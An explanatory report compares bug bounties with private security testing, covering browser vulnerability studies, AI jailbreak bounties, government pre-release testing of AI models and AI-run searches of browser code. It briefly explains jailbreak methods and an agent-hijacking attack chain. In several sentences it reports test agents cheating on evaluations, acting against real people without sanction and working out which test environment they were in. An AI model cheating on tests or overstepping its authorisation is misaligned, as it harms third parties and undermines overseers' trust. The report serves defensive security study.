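# Bug bounties and private validation: finding vulnerabilities before release

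## What bug bounties and private validation are

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something its owner meant to prevent, such as showing one customer another customer's messages. Private validation is testing by a developer's own staff and tools, or by contractors and institutes the developer gives access to. The developer pays for this work or agrees its terms in advance, regardless of what the testers find. Many software companies use both methods on the same product, and since 2023 AI model developers have also offered bounties.

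*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's programme, defines a bug bounty as a scheme in which a firm rewards outsiders for finding bugs in its own systems, in order to make those systems more secure. The definition excludes exploit brokers, who trade in flaws in other companies' products. A bounty also gives outsiders permission to look for bugs, since someone who probes a company's servers uninvited may be breaking the law. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme as authorising hackers to test a product and paying them for what they report.

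### How the two practices differ

Suppose a company has built an app for sending money by phone and plans to launch it in two months.

Under private validation, a company's engineers run automated scanners over every new version. The scanners catch well-known mistakes such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. The company also hires a security firm for ten days and gives its testers the source code, design documents and some test accounts. On the fourth day, the testers notice that the server will send an account statement to anyone who asks for it by number, without checking who is asking. The company pays the firm for the ten days regardless of what the testers find.

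The company first writes a scope, which states the systems, attacks and results the bounty covers. Here it might allow attacks on a preview version of the app that holds play money, and rule out attacks on the partner bank. Outsiders then try to break the app within those limits. One of them sends two refund requests in the same fraction of a second, and the app refunds the payment twice. The company's staff triage the report, which means they check whether it is valid, new and serious, and send it to the people who can fix the flaw. The company might pay the finder $3,000. If a second person reports the same flaw a day later, that report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing.

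| | Private validation | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff, contractors and institutes that the developer chooses | Anyone who accepts the rules, or anyone on an invitation list |
| What testers can see | Often source code, design documents and internal accounts | Usually only what a customer sees, unless the code is public |
| What the developer pays for | Time, or an agreed piece of work | Each valid and new report |
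| Who learns of a finding | The testers and the people the developer chooses to tell | The finder, the developer and any platform between them; often the public after the fix |
| When it happens | Any stage, from the first builds onward | Mostly after release, sometimes on a preview |

The difference in payment matters most when nobody finds anything. The British government's guidance for its digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, calls for a report after every round of tests that explains what the testers did as well as what they found, so a hired firm that finds nothing should still list what it tried. A bounty that brings in no reports leaves no such list, and the app may be sound or the reward may have been too low to attract skilled researchers.

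Private validation and bounties also differ in who controls the findings. Under the same guidance, the testers' report is a sensitive document for the technical team, the service owner and the senior managers who need to understand the risks. In a bounty, the finder knows about the flaw before the company does, so the company has to give that person a reason to delay publishing it. Google's rules for its browser allowed finders to publish once Google had fixed the flaw and promised to credit them by name in the release notes (Chromium Blog, *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research*, 2010).

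### From development build to public release

Software usually reaches its users in steps. A development build is a version that programmers are still changing, and its users are mostly those programmers and other testers. A preview, often called a beta, goes to a limited group of people who accept that it may break. The public release goes to everyone. Google's browser has a channel for each step, named Dev, Beta and Stable. The 2010 bounty covered all three because, according to the announcement, finding and fixing bugs before they reached Stable was best for everyone.

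The payment app is now a development build. A month before launch, it might go to a few hundred customers, with a low limit on what each can send. A flaw could then cost a real person money for the first time. Under the British guidance, a third party should test a service before it enters public beta or handles real user data, so outside testing would come just before this preview. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, a standard for teams at the UK Health Security Agency, requires a test before the first release to production, at least once a year, and after any significant change of architecture.

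Bounty hunters tend to report flaws after a stable release rather than during development. In the records Atefi and colleagues collected for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, 1,297 outsiders had reported flaws in stable releases and only 198 in development releases. For Mozilla's Firefox, the figures were 413 and 285.

The traditional argument for finding flaws before release is that they become more expensive to repair at each stage of development. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing*, a 2002 study for the US standards institute NIST, reproduced Barry Boehm's classic data from 1976. In that data, a defect that costs 0.2 units to repair while a team is writing the requirements costs 1.2 during coding, 5 in system testing and 15 at installation, a 75-fold rise. A 1995 study from the telecoms company Nortel put the cost of repair once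 software is in operation at 470 to 880 times the cost at the start.

That rule is much weaker than its fame suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. When they looked for the rule's origins, nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 textbook and related works, with data from large systems of the 1970s that nobody can now re-examine. Their own sample has a limit: every project used the same development method, one promoted by the employer of two of the authors. But the browser records do not show a constant penalty for lateness either. Atefi and colleagues found that Chromium's developers took 12 days on average to patch a flaw in a development release and 81 days for one in a stable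 release, while at Firefox the order was reversed, at 103 days and 74. (Those are days elapsed, which may say little about hours worked.)

For vulnerabilities, a better argument for early discovery is the harm they can do after release. The double refund might take one afternoon to correct either before or after launch, but after launch thieves may have used it first. The company must then trace the losses and repay customers. It must also get a new version onto every phone. The flaw stays open on each phone until the customer installs that version, and attackers can learn from the patch where to look. Before release, the company bears only the cost of the repair. The saving from early discovery therefore depends on how much harm a flaw could do in use, which is far greater for a payment app than for a wallpaper app.

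### Penetration tests, red teams and disclosure policies

The hired firm's ten days in the example are a penetration test, which is a form of private validation. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. One version of the definition gives them all the available documentation, including source code. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* reproduces a passage in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares the test to a financial audit, where the auditor checks that the finance team's routine works but doesn't keep the books for it. On that view, a company that relies on one penetration test to find its flaws misunderstands the test's purpose.

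A red team attacks the whole organisation, not just its software. NIST's *red team* defines it as an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary to show what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. A red team hired by the payment company might ignore the code and instead telephone the support desk, persuade a clerk to change the email address on a customer's account, and then use the "forgotten password" link to take the account over. AI developers use the term more loosely, for almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. A red-team bounty, as used here, pays for defeating a named protection, such as an AI model's safeguards, rather than for finding any flaw.

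A vulnerability disclosure policy invites reports without offering money. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a 2020 order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, required federal civilian agencies to publish one. Each policy had to name the systems that people may test, explain where to send reports, and promise no legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Agencies could not limit participation to vetted testers, and could ask finders to keep a flaw private only for a reasonable, limited time. CISA suggested that agencies state that they would not pay for reports. It left bounties optional, noting that a reward may attract people who would not otherwise look but may also bring in more low-quality reports. The payment company needs a disclosure policy on launch day whether or not it runs a bounty, because a customer will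 eventually find a flaw and want to know where to report it.

Official usage varies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020), a White House memorandum issued the same day as CISA's directive used "vulnerability disclosure program" as an umbrella term for open policies, paid bounties and privately hired penetration tests. Anyone comparing agencies' figures has to check which meaning applies.

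### A short history

Most histories treat the one run by the browser company Netscape as the first bug bounty programme. An archive timeline from the University of Fribourg dates it to 10 October 1995, and Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) reported it the next day. The programme covered pre-release (beta) versions of Navigator 2.0. The first user to report a severe security bug won $1,000, and reports of lesser bugs earned merchandise. A spokesperson called it the first contest of its kind "as far as we can determine". According to *Implementation Flaws*, a book chapter on browser security, bugs in Netscape's browsers had been front-page news that year and had shaken public confidence.

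Few companies followed for some time. In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation offered $500 for each critical security bug, using start-up money from the Linux company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004). Google copied the $500 base reward for Chromium in January 2010 and offered $1,337 for particularly severe or clever bugs. Both programmes covered software that people were already using, and Google's also covered its preview channels.

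Commercial platforms appeared in the 2010s. Bugcrowd started in 2012, according to eWeek's *Vendors Finding Value in Bug Bounty Programs* (2015), and HackerOne became its best-known rival. A platform recruits testers, handles their payments and often does the initial triage, so a company with no following among hackers can run a bounty. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens found that platforms now structure the vast majority of bounty work. They interviewed hackers and concluded that this is piecework, in which hunters are paid per bug, bear the risk of finding nothing, and have none of the job security or access of a company's own security staff.

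The US government's first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran on HackerOne from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public websites. According to the Department of Defense's *Hack the Pentagon Fact Sheet* (2016), the first report arrived after 13 minutes. The 1,410 participants sent in 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* adds that earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws, and that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. The $1 million figure is the department's own estimate for an audit it never commissioned, so it is weak evidence that bounties are cheaper.

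### Bounties for AI models, and the terms they use

Wang and colleagues name Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have started new programmes in the last several years as AI systems have grown. The earliest announcement they cite is OpenAI's, from 2023. Some of these programmes pay for reports of ordinary software flaws, while others pay for reports of a kind of failure that conventional software does not have.

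A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can learn things that its developer does not want it to pass on, such as how to make a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure to prevent it from passing them on. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for this information, or can add a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that reads the system's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

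A jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards so that the model gives an answer it would normally withhold. For example, the user might present a forbidden question as a scene in a novel. A jailbreak fits the definition of a vulnerability given above, although there is often no faulty line of code to correct. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain. It is much more serious than a trick that works once, because anyone attempting a dangerous project would need many answers, and a universal jailbreak would save them from finding a new trick for each.

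In August 2024, the AI developer Anthropic announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safeguard system it had not yet deployed (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). To count as universal, a method had to get answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic chose the participants and gave them early access, much as a company does with contractors. The program was still a bounty because the reward depended on breaking the safeguards, not on hours worked.

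## Testing in private before outsiders are invited

Most developers test in private first, because they pay no reward for flaws they find themselves and no stranger learns of them. The team decides what must never happen, reviews the design and code, runs automated tests, and brings in experts to attack the result. It then fixes the flaws found and tests again. AI developers follow roughly the same order but use different tests.

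### Deciding what must not happen

Security engineers call this step threat modelling. The payment company's list might begin with "nobody moves money without the account owner's approval" and "nobody reads another customer's statement". The team writes beside each entry who might break it, such as a stranger, a customer with an ordinary account or a clerk on the support desk. A team that thinks only of strangers will test the login page hard but may never check what a logged-in customer can request, and so miss the flaw in the account statements.

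A browser runs each web page in a sandbox, an isolated process with little access to the computer, while a parent process has wide access. When Mozilla looks for ways out of the sandbox, it assumes that an attacker has already taken over the page's process, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Google encourages its programmers to add a SECURITY.md file to their code that explains where trusted code meets untrusted input (*Stronger with every update*, 2026).

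For an AI model, the team traces how an ability could lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this risk modelling. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) advised testers worried about an inexperienced criminal to write the prompts such a person would write. Many developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protection. METR, an AI evaluation group, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy METR had studied for the report's first edition, in 2024, used such thresholds.

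A threat model contains only the dangers that somebody thought of. If the team never refers back to it in later tests, they probably wrote it for show. It is also a bad sign if the developer sets a threshold after seeing the results. AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold.

### Reviewing the design and the code

Design reviewers look for flaws in the plan that would remain even if the programmers carried it out perfectly. In the payment app, a reviewer might ask which part of the server checks that a statement belongs to the person requesting it. If each page does its own check, the team can move the check to one place that every request passes through, which removes a whole class of flaws.

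Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one by one and froze the templates by default. When it later used AI models to attack the browser, the logs recorded many attempts to escape the same way, and the frozen templates blocked them.

In a code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes in. This works well for catching a missing check or a misused function, but badly for flaws that can't be traced to one place in the code. Google points out that code that is safe by itself can become dangerous after a small, unrelated change somewhere else. Similarly, every line behind the payment app's double refund looks correct, and the flaw appears only when two requests overlap. Few new people read old code, either, and in 2026 AI searches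 found Firefox flaws that were 15 and 20 years old. If reviewers approve thousands of lines in a few minutes, or comment only on style, the review has probably failed.

No one can review a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, not written instructions. Reviewers can read the content policy, the design of the safeguards and the software around the model, but they have to test the model itself.

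### Automated tests and fuzzing

An ordinary automated test gives a program a known input and checks for the expected output, so it catches mistakes the programmer foresaw. Fuzzing looks for other mistakes by sending the program huge numbers of altered or random inputs and watching for failures.

Suppose the payment app accepts a short note with each transfer, written as a number followed by that many characters. The programmer tests "4RENT" and it works. A fuzzer starts from that valid note and changes it at random, thousands of times a second, producing "4RE", "4RENTRENT" and eventually "9RENT". The program now copies nine characters although only four arrived. The other five come from whatever is next in memory, which might be part of another customer's password. The program may not crash, so engineers run it with a checking tool such as AddressSanitizer, which reports an error as soon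 as the program reads beyond the note. The fuzzer saves "9RENT", which gives the programmer an input that reproduces the fault every time. Better fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new parts and alter those next, so they gradually test code deeper in the program.

Fuzzing is very good at finding memory errors in code that reads complicated input, such as images and fonts. Google still finds it especially effective for flaws that require a combination of seemingly unrelated operations in distant parts of Chrome. But a fuzzer can only detect flaws that produce a symptom it checks for, such as a crash. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss a server sending someone's statement to a stranger, because the server doesn't crash.

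Fuzzers can also miss flaws that appear only under rare conditions. Firefox stored one value for laying out tables in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. The value overflowed when a table had more rows than that and used a special setting for how many rows a cell spans. An extremely small page can trigger the flaw, but fuzzers missed it for years, probably because random changes seldom produce both conditions at once. Mozilla also describes sandbox escapes as notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

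Hours of fuzzing are a poor measure of quality. If the app rejects every note with a wrong checksum, nearly all random notes fail that check, and a month without a crash is almost no evidence that the code after the check is sound. A useful report includes how much of the code the inputs reached.

### Held-out tests and automated attacks on AI models

AI developers and institutes automatically test a model on large sets of questions and tasks, often using a second model to mark the answers. AISI calibrates its automatic markers against scores from human experts. These tests are inexpensive to run and cover many subjects, but they don't resemble real use, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

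A model may also have seen the answers to a test. Developers can guard against this with a held-out test, which they keep away from the people and data that shape the system. Anthropic faced this possibility in early 2026, when it asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. The model found a high percentage of them, but its training data might have included descriptions of those flaws. Anthropic therefore asked it to find new flaws in the current version, for which no answers had been published.

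Testers usually try different prompts and tools to get the best performance from a model. If they do this on the test questions, the final score will be too high, so AISI tunes on one set of tasks and measures performance on another.

Two July 2026 entries in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* show other ways a score can mislead. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on computing power for an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) changed the ability it measured. A single score is therefore weak evidence unless the developer states the tools and computing budget, and whether anyone read the records of what the model did.

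Automated attack generation is the nearest equivalent of fuzzing for safeguards. A program sends a request, checks whether the safeguards block it, alters the request and tries again. In February 2026 AISI introduced such a technique, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These programs can try far more variations than a person, but they may never find an attack that needs a different idea. If the developer trained its safeguard classifier on the same program's attacks, a good result may show only that the classifier recognises those attacks.

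### Penetration tests and expert red teams

Automated tools mostly find flaws one at a time, while a skilled person can see that two harmless-looking flaws are dangerous together. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two conventional software flaws and at first thought the product's other defences kept attackers from using them. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business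 day. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so users were exposed to the flaws until OpenAI fixed them.

Testers' findings depend heavily on the access the developer gives them. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with its classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences.

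The drawback of private testing is that some of the attacks it finds would be much harder for a criminal without the testers' access, as OpenAI notes. A release decision therefore has to weigh how likely a real attacker is to carry out the same attack, not just whether the finding is worth having.

Expert testing is deep but narrow. AISI's experts either follow a scenario with set steps or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. They usually test each scenario only once, so one failed attempt to break a safeguard is weak evidence that it works. In conventional software, it is a sign of bad work when a penetration test produces only a scanner's printout, or when the hired firm spends most of a ten-day test waiting for working accounts.

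### Fixing and retesting

According to Anthropic's account of using AI to write patches, a repair has to pass at least two checks: the original attack must no longer work, and the program must still do its job. For the double refund, the tester sends the two simultaneous requests again and then makes an ordinary refund. A careful team also looks for similar flaws, perhaps in the code for cancelled transfers. A typical bad repair blocks only the example in the report, such as by making the app reject "9RENT" while "8RENT" still works.

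Retesting catches the old flaw if it remains, as well as obvious damage to other features, but it may miss a new flaw the repair introduces. Google now uses AI agents to propose several repairs for most Chrome vulnerabilities, a critic agent to compare them, and other agents to write tests for every type of computer Chrome supports. A human developer then reviews the result.

Repairs to an AI model's safeguards are harder to check, because retraining a classifier to block one attack can change its decisions on many other inputs. The tester has to confirm that the jailbreak fails and that the model still answers harmless questions. From May 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the classifiers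 further. Once a developer has trained on a reported jailbreak, retesting with it no longer shows how well the safeguards handle unfamiliar attacks, so the next round needs new ones.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes test under an agreement with the developer, but unlike most private testers, they answer to a government and can bring secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In 2024, AISI described a three-tier process that it called a work in progress. The first tier consists of automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a written report. If the results are worrying or surprising, AISI spends another one to two weeks on tests that include manual work and some expert red-teaming. The third tier can take several more weeks and involves full red teams and sometimes studies that compare what people can do with and without the model.

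CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. That month CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow testing in classified environments. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

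Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework on top of these agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a classified set of tests determines whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners early access. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* cites a clause stating that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

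It is hard to establish how this works in practice. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a licensing system in practice.

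Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026 Anthropic declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to Britain's AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The US administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release but had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

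### AI-run searches of browser code

The largest recent change in private testing concerns ordinary software. Mozilla had asked older models, such as GPT-4, to read risky code and point out flaws, but too many of the answers were wrong. The newer method requires the model to show that a bug is real. Mozilla's system gives a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model runs the test, and if nothing happens, it can drop the idea or try another. Mozilla runs many of these searches in parallel, removes duplicates of known bugs, and passes the rest to engineers.

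Before Mozilla built its own system for finding vulnerabilities in Firefox, Anthropic searched the browser with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. While three researchers confirmed it and prepared the report, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to submit all its findings in bulk. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files in total. Mozilla later ran its own system with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

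| Developer and target | Security flaws | Severity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox (early 2026) | 22 found in two weeks | 14 high | 112 reports sent in all; not all concerned security |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 (April 2026) | 271 found with Mythos Preview | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | "Almost no", but no published rate |
| Google, Chrome 149 and 150 (mid-2026) | 1,072 fixed, found by any method | No breakdown | "Lower", but no published rate |

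The Chrome figure covers every security bug that Google fixed in those versions, whether or not AI found it. It exceeds the total for the previous 23 versions combined. Mozilla's records separate the sources better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them with older techniques such as fuzzing.

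The claim about false alarms at Mozilla comes from its engineer Brian Grinstead, in TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*. It is plausible because a test that crashes the browser is strong evidence of a bug, though it doesn't show how much the bug matters. Mozilla rates most memory errors as high severity from the symptoms alone and generally doesn't build an attack to check. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over a computer. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write working attacks for the flaws it had reported, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two successes, both in a test environment without the sandbox. The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them may not last, since AISI found significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations when it tested Mythos Preview.

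These searches also shifted the work from finding bugs to fixing them. Grinstead said Mozilla handled Anthropic's first hundred or so bugs much like an emergency (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)), and more than 100 people eventually contributed code to the wider effort. Small open-source projects don't have that many people. Google has begun scanning each change before it enters Chrome, and in May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. In its web applications, an internal agent called PageBreak has found over 500 cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser (Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

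An AI tester can itself do damage. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Google runs its code searches on locked-down machines without general internet access, where the models can read the source code but not change the local system.

### Where private testing remains weak

People tend to test a system with the same beliefs they had when they built it. If a Chrome programmer wrongly writes in SECURITY.md that an input is trustworthy, the critic agent that reads the file may dismiss a real flaw. Google partly addresses this by using models from several developers and scanning the same code repeatedly. Neither Google nor Anthropic treats private testing as enough. Google still pays outside researchers and asks them for flaws that add to what its own searches find. Anthropic describes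 bounties as a source of many varied reports, and expert teams as better at subtle attacks.

Tests leak into training because developers and researchers publish them, discuss them and tune their systems against them. Using fresh flaws and separate tasks for tuning helps, but fresh tests are expensive and stop being fresh once somebody uses them. An agent may also work out where it is. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. The classified American tests should leak less, but outside researchers can't judge their quality.

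Release dates can leave too little time for testing and repair. AISI has called rigorous testing on tight deadlines a key challenge, and its three tiers, run one after another, could easily use up a 30-day window before the developer had repaired anything. OpenAI fairly points out that continuing work goes deeper than a single test before launch, and its work with AISI was not tied to any one release. But the rounds of attack and repair ran from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so finishing them was not a condition of release.

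Secrecy is the hardest weakness to repair. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a trade-off in audits, where in-house reviewers expose fewer secrets than outside ones but raise more doubts about independence. Browser makers can partly solve the problem by publishing flaws after fixing them. Mozilla made twelve of its recent reports public early so that others could judge them, though it admits that the selection was somewhat arbitrary. Google discloses every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, but this rule doesn't cover bugs it catches earlier.

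AI developers publish less, partly because a detailed jailbreak could help attackers. OpenAI reports that, in the view of the AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger during their work together. AISI's post *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives no results and refers readers to the companies' websites.

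## Whether outsiders find flaws that insiders miss

A company that has tested its product privately has to decide whether to pay outsiders to search it again. The second search is more useful if outsiders find flaws that the staff would never have found than if they find flaws that the staff would have found a month later. Most of the evidence comes from Chrome and Firefox, whose makers publish flaws after fixing them and usually record who reported each one.

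### Two studies of Chrome and Firefox

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. So for about a quarter of the flaws that each company fixed and announced, an outsider reported the flaw before the company's own testers found it.

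According to the study, both programmes were good value compared with hiring. Network Computing reported that rewards cost an average of $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team. To match Chrome's bounty hunters, that developer would have needed to find about 167 flaws a year. But the rewards don't include the wages of the staff who check the reports. The comparison also counts every rewarded flaw as an extra discovery. If Google's engineers would soon have found half of Chrome's anyway, the rewards bought only half as many.

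Atefi and colleagues (2023) had far more data, with 25,358 reports of security flaws in Chromium and 6,066 in Firefox. They counted reports from a browser maker's own staff and automated tools as internal, and all others as external. This division isn't exact, because both browsers are open-source projects with volunteers who are neither employees nor outsiders.

Insiders and outsiders reported significantly different flaws. The flaws differed in severity, release channel, the component that contained them, and the type of weakness, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using memory the program has already given up. Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement the expertise of in-house teams.

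The severity of the flaws people find depends on the product as well as on who is searching. Finifter and colleagues found many more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome and attributed this to a difference in how the two browsers were built. An outsider who switched from Chrome to Firefox could therefore find more serious flaws without having become more skilled.

Atefi and colleagues also looked at flaws that attackers are known to have used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. These differed from the flaws that either insiders or bounty hunters reported. The researchers recommend giving hunters more reason to look for the types of flaws that attackers use.

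That advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The samples are small (a single flaw makes up more than 5% of the Firefox sample) and cover only detected attacks. They also leave out flaws that were found and fixed before attackers could use them. If bounty hunters caught every font-display flaw in time, none would appear among the 37, and their work on fonts would look misdirected even though it had succeeded.

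### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

Nobody can directly observe how hard a flaw is to find, so Atefi and colleagues used the probability of rediscovery as a proxy. A flaw that several people report independently was probably easier to find than a flaw reported by only one person.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted those that at least two separate parties had disclosed. They compared their results with those of a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment, who had counted the Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder.

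| Software | Flaws with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 (Ozment's count) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome, stable releases, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, high and critical severity | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All software that Herr and colleagues studied | 12.7% |

These rates depend on how researchers count. Herr and colleagues first published higher figures for both browsers, partly because they relied on the duplicate labels in Chromium's database. Many of those labels came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system, or marked several reports by the same person. The revised count requires reports from two different parties, though one can be Google, including through ClusterFuzz.

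Atefi and colleagues used rediscovery to measure how hard flaws were to find, and found that those in stable releases were harder to find than those in development releases. They infer that testers find most of the easy flaws during development, which leaves attackers with harder ones. This would be a considerable benefit of early testing, even if many flaws remain.

The measure is hard to interpret because rediscovery also depends on how many people are searching and for how long. Suppose ten people search a program, and each has a 2% chance of finding any particular flaw before the developer fixes it. About 9% of the flaws they find will have more than one finder. With twenty people, the figure rises to 18%, although the flaws are no easier to find.

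Flaws in Chromium's stable releases were rediscovered less often than flaws in its development releases, even though many more outsiders were reporting flaws in stable releases and developers took much longer to patch them. Both conditions should have increased rediscovery, so the lower rate suggests that the flaws in stable releases were harder to find. The evidence is weaker for Firefox, where flaws in development releases stayed open longer and people had more time to rediscover them. Fuzzers complicate the comparison for both browsers because they can search development builds continuously.

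About 89% of the Chrome flaws in the revised count had only one known finder, but others might have found some of them if Google hadn't fixed them first. Once a flaw is fixed, nobody can find it in the current version, so any rediscovery has to happen quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

Two parties can also find the same flaw at nearly the same time after it has gone unnoticed for years. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption, for a little over two years before a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other.

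### Why different finds are weak evidence

Insiders and outsiders could report very different flaws even if they were equally good at finding all of them. Suppose the payment company's staff test the server in March and plan to test the phone app in May. The company launches in April, and bounty hunters immediately start testing the phone app. By the end of April, the records contain server flaws from the staff and phone flaws from the hunters. The hunters found the phone flaws because they tested the app first, but the records could make them look better than the staff at testing phone apps.

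If a bounty pays well for one type of flaw and excludes another, those rules will partly determine which flaws outsiders report. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that higher rewards at Google drew experienced hunters towards more valuable targets. Insiders' records are also incomplete. A programmer who notices a missing check during code review may add it without filing a security report, so many of the easiest internal finds probably never enter the data.

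Wang and colleagues call it a major open question whether the high-value flaws from Google's bounty differ from those the company would have found internally through better programming tools, code review, and searches by its engineers and automated systems. They all worked with Google Research and had the company's private bounty records. If they couldn't answer the question with that data, a comparison of public reports is unlikely to settle it.

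Long-lived flaws are stronger evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss, since insiders had plenty of time to find them. Earlier penetration tests had missed all the valid flaws found in Hack the Pentagon. But the outsiders' advantage may have been their numbers, since more than a thousand people took part in the bounty. Outsiders can also miss flaws for years. AI searches found Firefox flaws that Mozilla's staff had missed for 15 and 20 years, and Mozilla's bounty had been open to outsiders that whole time.

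### Testers with different habits

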